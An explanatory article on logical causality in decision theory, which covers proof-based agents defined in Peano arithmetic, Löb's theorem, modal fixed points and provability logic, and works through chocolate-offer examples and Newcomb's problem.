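# Logical causality in decision theory: choosing by proving what an action implies

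## Background: a choice that is already fixed, and what arithmetic can say about proof

Logical causality is an idea in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its available actions. Ordinarily, an action matters because of what it causes, as when pressing a switch lights a lamp. An agent using logical causality instead looks for what it can prove from the statement that it takes a certain action, and chooses based on what it finds. Because this link between action and outcome is logical, it exists even where nothing causes anything, as in arithmetic.

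The idea answers a puzzle about determinism. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, pose it for a deterministic decision procedure running in a deterministic environment, such as an algorithm in a virtual world. The procedure will select exactly one action, so it seems ill-defined to ask what "would happen" if it selected a different one. But a procedure that compares its options needs an answer for every option, including those it will not take.

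Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, states the puzzle precisely, using two programs. The first, agent(), returns a number that stands for an action. The second, world(), runs agent() and returns a number that measures how well things turned out. The agent has the full source code of both. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, points out that neither program takes any input, so each has a single output fixed by its code, which seems to leave the agent little room to choose. If agent() in fact returns 1, then "agent() returns 2" is false in the same way that 2 + 2 = 5 is false.

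Philosophers call a conditional with a logically impossible "if" part a counterpossible. Some counterpossibles seem sensible. Soares and Fallenstein mention P = NP, the claim that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists think this claim is false. We can easily imagine how the Internet's encryption would fail if P = NP were true, and that would still seem the right thing to imagine after someone had proved the claim false. But standard logic gives no reason to prefer this consequence of a falsehood to any other.

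Nesov's solution starts from the fact that an agent can have a program's code without knowing what the code returns. An agent with the code of world() may be unable to work out its result, and it usually can't work out its own decision in advance either. But the decision is unusual because the agent itself makes "agent() returns 1" true or false by what it returns. So if it can show that returning 1 implies a good result, it can get that result by returning 1.

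This leaves the question of what sort of dependence that is. In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Slepnev (2014) contrasts it with ordinary causation, noting that it makes no sense to say that 1 + 1 = 2 causes 2 + 2 = 4, since both are simply true and neither comes first. But a choice seems to need something like a "because" between what the agent does and what it gets. Slepnev proposes writing the action and the outcome as two sentences of arithmetic and having the agent act if it is provable that acting implies the outcome. The rest of this section covers the logic behind "provable" and "implies".

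### Sentences, proofs and their numbers

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard system of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has a symbol for zero, a symbol S for the successor, or next number (so S0 is 1 and SS0 is 2), signs for addition, multiplication and equality, variables, and the usual logical words. Under the axioms, zero is not the successor of any number, and different numbers have different successors. The axioms also give rules for addition and multiplication, and they include induction, the principle that if something holds of 0, and holds of the next number whenever it holds of a number, then it holds of all numbers. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by fixed rules.

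The formula x + S0 = SS0 has a free variable, x, so it is neither true nor false until x is given a value. It is true if x is 1 and false otherwise. "There is an x such that x + S0 = SS0" is a closed sentence, meaning it has no free variable, and it is true. A closed sentence is true or false whether or not anyone knows which. For example, "The number of primes below 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is even" is already either true or false, though nobody has counted them. In much the same way, a deterministic agent's decision is already fixed, but not yet known, before the agent has finished deliberating.

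Arithmetic is about numbers, so to make it talk about formulas one turns formulas into numbers. This is Gödel numbering, after the logician Kurt Gödel. Many schemes work. For example, give the symbol 0 the code 1, S the code 2 and = the code 3. To encode a formula, raise the first prime to the code of its first symbol, the second prime to the code of its second symbol, and so on, and multiply. The formula 0 = 0 has codes 1, 3, 1, which gives

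2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270.

Anyone given the number 270 can factor it, read off the exponents and recover the formula. The false formula 0 = S0 has codes 1, 3, 2, 1, so its number is 2 × 27 × 25 × 7 = 9450. The notation ⌜X⌝ means the Gödel number of X.

A proof is a finite list of formulas, so it has a number too. Checking whether the number p encodes a proof of the formula with number n is a mechanical calculation, and PA's language can express any such calculation. It can therefore also express "there is a number p that encodes a proof of X". This sentence about numbers is written □X and read "X is provable in PA". Write ⊤ for a sentence that is true by logic alone and ⊥ for a contradiction. Then □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent. Since PA refutes 0 = S0, PA is inconsistent exactly when it has a proof whose last line is 0 = S0, the formula with number 9450.

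Three properties of □ do nearly all the work in what follows:

1. If PA proves X, then PA proves □X. An actual proof is a particular number, and PA can verify a particular calculation.
2. PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). Put a proof of "if X then Y" together with a proof of X, and one more step gives a proof of Y.
3. PA proves □X → □□X. This is the first property again, now as a theorem inside PA.

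The list does not contain □X → X, "if X is provable, then X". That omission is the subject of Löb's theorem below.

### What "implies" means

The arrow in these formulas is material implication. X → Y is false if X is true and Y is false, and true in every other case. X and Y need not be related. "If 0 = 1, then 2 + 2 = 4" and "if 0 = 1, then 2 + 2 = 5" are both true. Likewise, if PA proves that X is false, it can prove X → Y for any Y in another step or two. Logicians call this the principle of explosion.

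This is awkward for a theory of choice, because every action the agent does not take is a false premise. If it refuses a bet, then "if it accepts, it becomes rich" and "if it accepts, it is ruined" are both true. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post gave an example of the damage this can do. Let world() return 1000 if the agent takes action 1, and 5 otherwise. Suppose the agent relies on a module that estimates the probability of conditionals, and the module assigns 99% to both "action 1 implies 1" and "action 2 implies 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than action 1 would have returned. Yet both conditionals are true, the first because its premise is false.

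So an implication's truth is not enough reason for an agent to act on it. Provability is a stricter requirement, since a proof has to follow from the definitions of the agent and the world, and PA does not prove every true statement. It is harder to say whether provability is strict enough, because PA also proves some implications only by refuting their premises.

### Sentences that refer to themselves

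An agent that reasons about its own action needs a definition that mentions itself. The diagonal lemma makes this possible in arithmetic. Let Q(x) be any formula with one free variable, that is, any property of numbers that the language can express. The lemma supplies a closed sentence D such that PA proves

D ↔ Q(⌜D⌝).

In other words, D is provably equivalent to the statement that D's own number has the property Q.

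The proof uses substitution, and Raatikainen (2025) sets it out formally in *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*. Let B(x) be the formula "substituting x for the free variable in formula number x gives a sentence whose number has property Q". B(x) is itself a formula, so it has a number, k. Let D be the sentence B(k). D states that substituting k for the free variable in formula number k gives a sentence whose number has property Q. Formula number k is B(x), so the resulting sentence is B(k), which is D. D therefore states that its own number has property Q.

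If Q is about provability, the result is a fixed point, meaning a sentence provably equivalent to a statement about its own provability. Gödel's example is a sentence G with G ↔ ¬□G, which states that G is unprovable. If PA proved G, it would prove □G by the first property and ¬□G from G, which is a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true.

The self-reference has to go through a Gödel number. No sentence X satisfies X ↔ ¬X, because X would have to be both true and false, whereas X ↔ ¬□X has a solution. Decision theory uses the lemma to build sentences that refer to each other under the same restriction. Slepnev's slides *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals* define an agent and its universe as two sentences of PA without free variables, each defined in terms of the other. The action sentence A is true if the agent acts, and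 the outcome sentence O is true if the desired result comes about. O can contain A itself, but A contains only the Gödel number of O. Replacing O with its definition inside A's definition gives a single sentence that refers to its own Gödel number, which the lemma provides.

### Löb's theorem

A proof system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if it proves only true sentences. Peano arithmetic (PA) is sound because its axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules preserve truth. So □X → X, which means "if PA proves X, then X", is true for every X. But PA does not prove □X → X for every X.

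PA does not prove □X → X (if PA proves X, then X is true) for every sentence X. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in the 1950s, states that PA proves this implication only when it also proves X itself.

The proof uses a fixed point. Suppose PA proves □X → X. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L such that PA proves L ↔ (□L → X), so L states that if L is provable, then X holds. PA can now prove each of these lines:

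1. L → (□L → X). This is half of the equivalence that defines L.
2. □L → □(□L → X). By the first property of □, line 1 is provably provable, and the second property carries the □ across the arrow.
3. □L → (□□L → □X). This applies the second property once more, to the right-hand side of line 2.
4. □L → □X. The third property gives □□L whenever □L holds, so that condition can go.
5. □L → X. This combines line 4 with the assumption □X → X.
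6. L. Line 5 is exactly the statement to which L is equivalent.
7. □L. This is the first property, applied to line 6.
8. X. This follows from lines 5 and 7.

The assumption comes in only at line 5, and everything before it holds for any X. PA can also carry out the whole argument internally, so it proves □(□X → X) → □X for every X. The calculations about agents use this form constantly.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves the sentence H that asserts its own provability, H ↔ □H, because half of this definition is □H → H. This is odd, since nothing in the definition seems to decide whether H is true. By contrast, PA does not prove Gödel's sentence, which asserts its own unprovability.

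Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem with ⊥ in place of X. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent. If PA proved this sentence, it would also prove ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

This is a limit on formal proof within one system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the theorem does not rule out showing a theory consistent by a conclusive argument from outside it, and for many theories such an argument exists. Similarly, in all the work on agents that reason in PA, the agent's proofs cannot appeal to PA's soundness, but a person proving a theorem about the agent can, as Slepnev does in his 2014 post.

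The second theorem also shows that a consistent system can be unsound. If □⊥ is added to PA as a new axiom, the resulting system is consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a proof of ¬□⊥ in PA, which the theorem rules out. But the system is unsound, because its new axiom is a false statement about what PA can prove.

Provability logic treats □ as an operator with its own rules, so one can reason about □ without writing out proofs in PA. Logicians have studied it in this form since the early 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. The standard system is GL, named for Gödel and Löb. Robert Solovay proved that GL's theorems are exactly the general laws that PA can prove about its own □. GL is also decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can tell whether any given formula is a theorem. In *A primer on provability logic*, Fallenstein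 (2014) notes that this problem is PSPACE-complete, so long formulas can take a great deal of computation to check, but suspects that most formulas of interest for decision theory are short.

### Where the idea came from

The use of this logic for choice grew out of discussions on LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009. Yudkowsky had been describing, in fragments, a "timeless decision theory" meant to replace both causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, and evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for. Wei Dai had little hope that the full theory would appear soon and proposed his own alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August and notes that it does not yet use the theory's later name, updateless decision theory (UDT).

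Dai asked what follows if an agent's source code returns one output rather than another. Every program that runs the code as part of itself receives that output, and so does any program that runs different code that always gives the same answer. A program that uses only the first bit of the answer also depends on it. Dai's agent considers all of these consequences when it chooses its output. He assumed that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" works them out, but did not specify how.

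Six days later Yudkowsky summarised his own theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009): an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it carries out, wherever that computation runs. His example was two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both computing 123 × 456. If an observer knows the exact physical state of each, the usual rules for causal graphs imply that any remaining uncertainty about one display should be independent of uncertainty about the other. But anyone who learned that the Mars calculator shows 56,088 would conclude that the Venus calculator shows it too, before light could travel between them. The displays are linked because both depend on the result of the multiplication, a fact of arithmetic that the observer hadn't worked out.

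In the same discussions, Gary Drescher proposed an agent closer to the later proof-based agents. As Yudkowsky reports in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Drescher's agent has known facts and a system of inference, and takes the action that, under that system, implies the facts it most prefers.

In a post of August 2010, Slepnev used a search for formal proofs as the subroutine that Dai had left unspecified. He claimed credit only for this formalisation, and traced the idea behind it through Vladimir Nesov's "ambient control" back to Dai and Yudkowsky. Nesov published his own account that September. He chose the word "ambient" because such an agent has no particular location from which it controls its environment. It has influence wherever something about the environment follows from a statement about its decision.

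The version with sentences of arithmetic came later, and the 2014 post stated it compactly in provability logic. In his slides, Slepnev asks which decision is correct, "never mind the reasoning cost", and says he isn't interested in modelling human decisions or building fast algorithms.

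## One action and one outcome: the rule and its four simplest cases

The simplest decision problem in Slepnev's slides is the question "Would you like some chocolate?" The agent gets chocolate if it says yes and doesn't if it says no. Slepnev wants to model this with two deterministic mathematical objects, an agent and a universe. The universe's description should contain the agent's, and the agent should have both full descriptions and decide by reasoning about them. Two sentences are enough for this. The action sentence A is true if the agent says yes, and the outcome sentence O is true if it gets chocolate.

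The terms of the offer give the definition of O, which here is O ↔ A. The agent's rule gives the definition of A:

A ↔ □(A → O).

In words, the rule is "I say yes if and only if it is provable that my saying yes implies that I get chocolate." If PA has no such proof, A is false, so "no" is the default answer.

The agent says yes to this offer. O is equivalent to A, so A → O is equivalent to A → A, which PA proves. Therefore □(A → O) is true, which makes A and O true.

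If the offer is reversed, so that saying no earns the chocolate, then O ↔ ¬A. The agent's rule keeps the same form. Here A is false and O is true, so the agent says no and gets chocolate again. Slepnev comments that it feels as though A is trying to make O true, but A is a statement about numbers, so the explanation has to come from the logic.

### The four cases

If an outcome O depends only on the agent's answer, there are only four possibilities: O is true whatever the answer is (O = ⊤), false whatever the answer is (O = ⊥), true exactly when the answer is yes (O = A), or true exactly when the answer is no (O = ¬A). Here "=" means that PA proves the two sentences equivalent. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* gives the solutions for A, in the same order, as ⊤, □⊥, ⊤ and □⊥, but omits most of the checking. The three properties of □ from the background section are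 enough to verify all four solutions.

Suppose O = ⊤, so the agent gets chocolate whatever it does. Then A → ⊤ is true by logic alone, so PA proves it. By the first property, PA also proves □(A → ⊤), which is equivalent to A. So A = ⊤, and the agent says yes. The same argument works for O = A, because A → A is also true by logic alone.

If O = ⊥, there is no chocolate to be had. A → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬A, so the rule becomes A ↔ □¬A: the agent says yes if and only if it is provable that it says no. This looks like a contradiction, but it has a solution, which PA finds as follows:

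1. □⊥ → □¬A. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof of ⊥ extends to a proof of ¬A.
2. □⊥ → A. This is line 1 again, since □¬A is equivalent to A.
3. A → □¬A. This is the other half of the rule.
4. A → □□¬A. The third property of □ takes □¬A to □□¬A.
5. A → □A. PA proves □¬A → A, so a proof of □¬A extends to a proof of A.
6. A → □⊥. By lines 3 and 5, if A holds then both A and ¬A are provable, and together they give a contradiction.

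Lines 2 and 6 give A = □⊥. Since PA is in fact consistent, □⊥ is false, and the agent says no.

The last case, O = ¬A, is the reversed offer. The implication A → ¬A is equivalent to ¬A, so the rule is again A ↔ □¬A, which gives A = □⊥. The agent says no, as before, but this time it gets the chocolate.

| Definition of O | Solution for A | Truth value of A | O is equivalent to | Truth value of O |
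| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ⊤ | ⊤ | true | ⊤ | true |
| ⊥ | □⊥ | false | ⊥ | false |
| A | ⊤ | true | ⊤ | true |
| ¬A | □⊥ | false | ¬□⊥ | true |

O is true in every row except the one where its definition makes it false.

The agent gets chocolate under both offers, but for different reasons. Under the original offer, it says yes because there is a proof in PA that saying yes leads to chocolate. Under the reversed offer, saying no leads to chocolate, but the agent's rule only concerns proofs about saying yes. It therefore says no by default, which happens to be the right answer.

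PA also can't prove what the agent does under the reversed offer. To prove ¬A, it would have to prove ¬□⊥, its own consistency, and it can't prove A because it is sound and A is false. The agent's answer is still definite because it depends on whether A is true, not on whether A is provable. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use the same convention for players that are formulas of PA. A player cooperates if the resulting sentence is true of the natural numbers and defects if it is false.

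### One solution, and only one

The rule defines A in terms of A. A definition like that can be impossible to satisfy, as X ↔ ¬X is, or it can fail to determine A. For example, every sentence satisfies X ↔ X, so an agent with the rule "I act if and only if I act" could either act or not. The modal fixed-point theorem shows that the proof-based rule has neither problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved the theorem independently in 1975.

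The theorem concerns the provability logic GL. Let φ(p) be a formula in which the letter p occurs only inside □. Then there is a formula B, which doesn't contain p and has no letters that φ(p) lacks, such that GL proves

B ↔ φ(B).

The theorem guarantees that a solution B exists, that it can be written without self-reference, and that any other solution is provably equivalent to it.

Barasz and colleagues extend the uniqueness result to arbitrary sentences of arithmetic. If two closed sentences satisfy the same equation of this kind, PA proves them equivalent, even if they are written very differently. So every agent that obeys the rule under the original offer says yes.

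One of the encyclopedia's examples of a suitable φ(p) is □(p → q), which is the agent's rule when q stands for an outcome that doesn't depend on the action. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, a page from a website of mathematical explanations, gives a procedure for solving such equations. The first step here is to replace the whole □ statement with ⊤, which gives the trial solution p = ⊤. Substituting this for p inside the □ then gives □(⊤ → q), which is equivalent to □q. Checking that □q is a solution requires proving □q ↔ □(□q → q), and the harder direction is Löb's theorem in the form that PA itself proves.

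The solution has the same shape even when the outcome contains the action. For every O, PA proves

A ↔ □O.

The agent acts exactly when PA proves outright that the outcome comes about. If PA proves O, it also proves A → O, so □O implies A. Conversely, A is equivalent to a □ statement, so A implies □A, as in lines 3 to 5 above. A proof of A and a proof of A → O together give a proof of O. With a single action and a single outcome, the shorter rule "act if and only if the outcome is provable" would therefore give the same results. The words "if I act" make a difference once there are several actions to compare.

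With this equivalence, both versions of the chocolate problem become sentences from the background section. Under the original offer, O is A, so A ↔ □A. This makes A the sentence that asserts its own provability, which is true by Löb's theorem. Under the reversed offer, O is ¬A, so O ↔ ¬□O, which makes O Gödel's sentence. "The agent gets chocolate" is then equivalent to "it is unprovable that the agent gets chocolate", and is true but unprovable.

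The requirement that p stay inside □ applies only to the agent. In a comment on Slepnev's 2014 post, Benja Fallenstein proposed a general definition in which a decision theory is a set of formulas with every letter inside a □, while the formulas of a decision problem can mention the actions directly. Fallenstein compared this with agents that are programs, where the universe may run the agent but the agent may only reason about the universe.

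### From provability logic to arithmetic

Solovay's completeness theorem of 1976 connects the fixed-point theorem, which is about GL, to the agent's rule, which is about PA. A formula of provability logic becomes a sentence of arithmetic when we replace its letters with any sentences of arithmetic and read □ as "provable in PA". GL proves the formula if and only if PA proves every sentence we can get this way.

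The four cases rely on the easier half of this, from GL to PA. If GL proves that an equation has the solution □⊥, then so does PA. The harder half is that if GL fails to prove a formula, then PA fails to prove at least one of the corresponding sentences, so GL proves every formula whose corresponding sentences are all provable in PA. Solovay showed this by taking a finite tree of "possible worlds" in which the formula is false and imitating the tree inside arithmetic with intricate self-referential sentences. *Solovay's completeness without fixed points* (Pakhomov 2017) gives a newer proof.

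The solutions for A in the four cases have no letters, so each corresponds to one sentence of arithmetic, which PA proves exactly when GL proves the solution. Since GL is decidable, a mechanical procedure can determine what the agent does, even though no such procedure exists for arithmetic as a whole. When a formula still has letters in it, GL's failure to prove it doesn't show which replacements for the letters give sentences that PA fails to prove.

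### Calculating with ranks

The easiest such procedure uses a table. Its rows are ranks, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each sentence gets a truth value at every rank. Within a rank, "not", "and" and "implies" work as usual. There are two further rules for □:

- At rank 0, every sentence of the form □X is true.
- At rank n, □X is true if X is true at all ranks below n, and false otherwise.

The value of □X at a given rank depends only on earlier rows. Since the agent's rule makes A equivalent to a □ statement, one can fill in the table from the top without already knowing A. For the reversed offer, it begins like this:

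| Rank | A, equivalent to □(A → O) | O, equivalent to ¬A | A → O |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | true | false | false |
| 1 | false | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | true |

At rank 0, A is true because it is equivalent to a □ statement. That makes O false, so A → O is false. At rank 1, A is false because A → O is false at rank 0, and O is therefore true. □(A → O) is false at every later rank for the same reason, so A stays false and O stays true.

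For O = A, by contrast, A → O is true at rank 0, so A stays true at every later rank. For O = ⊥, the A column is the same as in the table above, but O is false at every rank. Arbital's worked example is Gödel's sentence, which is false at rank 0 and true from rank 1 on, like O in the reversed offer. According to the same page, the values for a formula with n boxes settle by rank n, so the table needs no rows beyond that. The agent's rule here has one box, so its values settle by rank 1.

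The value that persists at high ranks is the sentence's actual truth value. This is because every formula without letters is equivalent to a combination of formulas □ⁿ⊥ (⊥ with n boxes in front), joined by "not", "and", "implies" and the like. *On GL* (Boolos 2010) describes this as one of the oldest results of provability logic. In the table, □ⁿ⊥ is true at ranks below n and false from rank n on. In reality, all these formulas are false. PA doesn't prove ⊥, so □⊥ is false. PA doesn't prove falsehoods, so it doesn't prove □⊥ either, which makes □□⊥ false, and so on. At a high enough rank, every □ⁿ⊥ in the combination therefore has its actual truth value, and so does the whole formula.

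The table also shows whether a sentence without letters is provable in PA, which is the case exactly when the sentence is true at every rank. Under the reversed offer, O is true, but PA can't prove it because O is false at rank 0. Rank 0 describes a situation in which □⊥ holds, meaning that PA is inconsistent, and the agent says yes but gets no chocolate. PA can't rule this situation out, because it can't prove its own consistency.

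Logicians have a separate system, GLS, for truth rather than provability. Kashima and Kato (2023), in *Semantical cut-elimination for the provability logic of true arithmetic*, describe it as a formal account of arithmetical truth. Ryan Kavanagh's *A primer on provability logic*, which shares its title with Fallenstein's, sets out its axioms. GLS has all the theorems of GL, and also □X → X for every X. It lacks GL's rule that if X is a theorem, so is □X. With that rule, it could derive from □⊥ → ⊥ the false claim that PA proves its own consistency. Because GLS includes □⊥ → ⊥, it proves that the agent says no to the reversed offer, which PA can't prove.

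### Where the link between action and outcome lies

Textbook decision theory usually treats an outcome as a function of the action, such as f(x), where x can be any action. A and O are both closed sentences, so neither has a free variable like x.

A and O are connected by the way they are built. O contains A as a part, and under the reversed offer O is A with a "not" in front. A can't contain O in the same way, because each sentence would then be longer than the other. Instead, A contains a number from which a fixed calculation yields the Gödel number of A → O. Read literally, A is the claim that some number encodes a proof of the formula with that Gödel number.

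The outcome O may contain a sentence A* that describes the same agent in different words, rather than an exact copy of A. If PA proves A ↔ A*, then it proves A → A*, and the agent says yes just as it would with an exact copy. Abram Demski, another commenter on the 2014 post, counts this as an advantage because nobody has to specify where in the universe the agent is. The agent automatically treats anything provably equivalent to itself as a copy. But if A and A* have the same truth value and PA can't prove it, the rule doesn't account for the connection.

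In one sense, A determines O, because what the agent gets depends on which rule it follows. If we keep the agent's rule but change the definition of O from A to ¬A, the truth value of A changes so that O stays true. If we instead keep the definition O ↔ A but replace the agent with one that always says no, then A = ⊥ and O is false.

But each of these comparisons is between different pairs of sentences. Within a single pair, no time passes and nothing changes. O has a fixed truth value, just as 2 + 2 = 4 does, and A doesn't change it. Logic alone also doesn't give the pair a direction. Under the original offer, PA proves A ↔ O, which is symmetric. We call A the action and O the outcome because A is the sentence that the agent's rule defines.

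For this reason, some people may find "causality" too strong a word. Demski wouldn't call the rule "logical causality", because to him the name suggests that the rule can answer any mathematical "what if", such as "What if π = 3?". The rule only handles suppositions about the agent's own actions.

### Why the rule needs proof and not just truth

The □ makes the rule harder to work with, and a simpler rule would leave it out:

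A ↔ (A → O).

An agent with this rule acts (A) if and only if acting implies the outcome (A → O). Suppose A is false. Then A → O is true, because its "if" part is false, and the rule makes A true, which is a contradiction. So A is true, and by the rule A → O is true too. Therefore O is true.

This argument works for any O. If O were 0 = S0, it would show that 0 equals 1. Logicians call this Curry's sentence, after Haskell Curry. Its everyday version is "If this sentence is true, then the moon is made of cheese." An agent that could have it as a rule would get any outcome, including impossible ones.

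Arithmetic avoids this because it has no general way to build such a sentence. When O is ⊥, the rule reduces to A ↔ ¬A, which no sentence satisfies. The diagonal lemma doesn't help, because it only builds sentences about properties that arithmetic can express, and truth isn't one of them. If a formula True(x) held of exactly the Gödel numbers of true sentences, the lemma would give a sentence D equivalent to ¬True(⌜D⌝), and D would be true if and only if it wasn't. This contradiction proves Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic can't define its own truth. Arithmetic can, however, express provability.

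The □ blocks Curry's argument. Suppose A is true. Then the rule gives □(A → O), which means that A → O is provable. Deriving O also requires A → O itself, and by Löb's theorem, PA can prove that □(A → O) implies A → O only if it already proves A → O. So the definition of A doesn't force O to be true.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses nearly the same construction. Its sentence L satisfies L ↔ (□L → X), which is Curry's sentence with one □ added. If L and □L → X are provably equivalent, then so are the statements that each is provable:

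□L ↔ □(□L → X).

This is the agent's rule, with □L as the action and X as the outcome.

Truth would also be useless as a test, even if arithmetic could express it. For an agent that follows the rule with the □, A → O is true whatever O is. If the agent doesn't act, A is false and the implication holds trivially. If it does act, PA proves A → O, and PA is sound. So A → O is true in all four cases, including the one where there is no chocolate. But PA proves it only for O = ⊤ and O = A, so the agent acts only in those two cases.

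## Several actions and outcomes: the general rule and Newcomb's problem

The rule A ↔ □(A → O) uses only proofs about saying yes, which is enough for one yes-or-no question with one thing to gain. An agent that has more options, or likes some outcomes better than others, has to compare proofs about all its options. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* gives a general procedure for this.

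The procedure uses several action sentences, A₁ to Aₘ, and several outcome sentences, O₁ to Oₙ. An action is now a choice of truth values for all the action sentences at once. With two action sentences there are four possible actions: both true, only the first true, only the second true, and both false. An outcome is likewise a choice of truth values for all the outcome sentences, and the agent ranks the outcomes from best to worst. The procedure has three steps:

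1. Write down every statement of the form "if the agent takes this action, this outcome results", and keep the ones that PA proves. If PA proves none of them, take a default action, such as the one that makes every action sentence false.
2. Among the statements that are left, find the best outcome and take the action paired with it. If several actions are paired with that outcome, take whichever comes first in some fixed order.
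3. Define each action sentence to be true exactly when the chosen action makes it true.

The first step is finite because m action sentences and n outcome sentences give only 2ᵐ⁺ⁿ statements. The list can pair one action with several incompatible outcomes, since PA proves every implication whose "if" part it refutes. The post claims that these spurious implications never leave the agent worse off.

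The result of the first two steps depends only on which implications PA proves, so nothing has to carry them out. The third step therefore defines each action sentence as a combination of □ statements, with every mention of the agent's own action inside a □. The fixed-point theorem also holds for several such equations at once, so the action sentences exist and are unique up to provable equivalence in PA.

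### The formula for one action and one outcome

The procedure is simple when there is only one action sentence, a, and one outcome sentence, o. Suppose that the agent wants o to be true and that the fixed order puts "yes" before "no". The four statements to consider are a → o, a → ¬o, ¬a → o and ¬a → ¬o.

The agent then says yes in two situations. In one, PA proves a → o, so that saying yes secures the good outcome. In the other, PA proves neither a → o nor ¬a → o, but it does prove a → ¬o. The best outcome on the list is then a bad one, and "yes" is the first action paired with it. Putting the two situations together gives

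□(a → o) ∨ (□(a → ¬o) ∧ ¬□(a → o) ∧ ¬□(¬a → o)).

The condition ¬□(a → o) is unnecessary, because whenever it fails, the part before the "or" is true anyway. This leaves

□(a → o) ∨ (□(a → ¬o) ∧ ¬□(¬a → o)).

In the original chocolate offer, o = a, so the first part is □(a → a). PA proves a → a, so A = ⊤ and the agent says yes.

Under the reversed offer, o = ¬a. The first part becomes □(a → ¬a), which is equivalent to □¬a. In the second part, ¬a → o becomes ¬a → ¬a, which PA proves, so the second part is false. The equation is therefore A ↔ □¬A, as it was under the simple rule, and the agent again says no. This time it says no because PA proves that saying no leads to chocolate, and not just by default.

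The two rules disagree only when there is no chocolate to be had, that is, when o = ⊥. Then a → o is equivalent to ¬a, a → ¬o is provable, and ¬a → o is equivalent to a. The equation becomes

A ↔ □¬A ∨ ¬□A.

A is true in the solution worked out below, so the agent says yes, whereas under the simple rule it said no. Neither answer lowers its payoff.

With two action sentences, a direct argument is often quicker than writing out the formulas. The post's example is O ↔ A₁ ∧ ¬A₂. Suppose A₁ is true if the agent presses a green button, A₂ is true if it presses a red one, and there is a prize for pressing green alone. PA proves that pressing green alone wins the prize, so the best outcome is on the list, and the agent takes some action that PA has paired with it. If that action were pressing both buttons, PA would have proved "if the agent presses both, it wins". Since PA is sound, the agent would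 then win by pressing both, which contradicts the rules of the prize. The same argument rules out every other action except pressing green alone, so that is what the agent does.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the standard test case for theories of choice that go beyond ordinary causation. An agent faces two closed boxes and can take both ("two-boxing") or only box 2 ("one-boxing"). Box 1 always contains $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a perfect predictor predicts its choice and puts $1,000,000 in box 2 if it predicts one-boxing, and nothing otherwise. One-boxers therefore leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. Two-boxing still looks attractive because box 2 is already full or empty when the agent chooses, and taking box 1 adds $1,000 either way.

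Slepnev writes the problem with four sentences of arithmetic. A is true if the agent one-boxes, P if the predictor predicted one-boxing, B1 if the agent gets the $1,000, and B2 if it gets the $1,000,000. Three equations describe the situation:

- P ↔ A. The prediction is correct.
- B1 ↔ ¬A. The agent gets the contents of box 1 if and only if it two-boxes.
- B2 ↔ P. The million is there if and only if the predictor predicted one-boxing.

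These equations leave out the fact that the prediction came first. PA can prove that the sentences P and A have the same truth value.

The fourth equation defines A. The best outcome is the money from both boxes, then the million alone, then the thousand alone. For each outcome in turn, the agent asks whether one-boxing provably leads to it, and then whether two-boxing does. It acts on the first test that succeeds. By the other equations, B1 is equivalent to ¬A and B2 to A, so each test simplifies:

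| Test | Implication that PA must prove | Equivalent to | Action if the test succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One-boxing gets both amounts | ¬A | one-box |
| 2 | Two-boxing gets both amounts | A | two-box |
| 3 | One-boxing gets only the million | ⊤ | one-box |
| 4 | Two-boxing gets only the million | A | two-box |
| 5 | One-boxing gets only the thousand | ¬A | one-box |
| none | | | two-box |

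Getting both amounts would require both ¬A and A, which is impossible. So "if the agent one-boxes, it gets both" is equivalent to "the agent doesn't one-box", which is the first row, and "if the agent two-boxes, it gets both" is equivalent to "the agent doesn't two-box", which is A. The third implication restates the problem's rule for one-boxing, so PA proves it. Test 3 therefore always succeeds, and the later tests never matter.

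So the agent one-boxes if test 1 succeeds, or if test 2 fails:

A ↔ □¬A ∨ ¬□A.

This is the equation from the offer with no chocolate. The rank method, where □X is true at a rank if X is true at all lower ranks, solves it in a few rows:

| Rank | □¬A | □A | A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | false |
| 2 | false | false | true |
| 3 | false | false | true |

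From rank 2 on, neither ¬A nor A has been true at every lower rank, so A stays true.

A formula without self-reference has the same column. □⊥ is true at rank 0 only, and □□⊥ is true at ranks 0 and 1 only. So □□⊥ → □⊥ is true at rank 0, false at rank 1, and true from then on. PA therefore proves

A ↔ (□□⊥ → □⊥).

Since □□⊥ is false, A is true. The agent one-boxes and gets the million.

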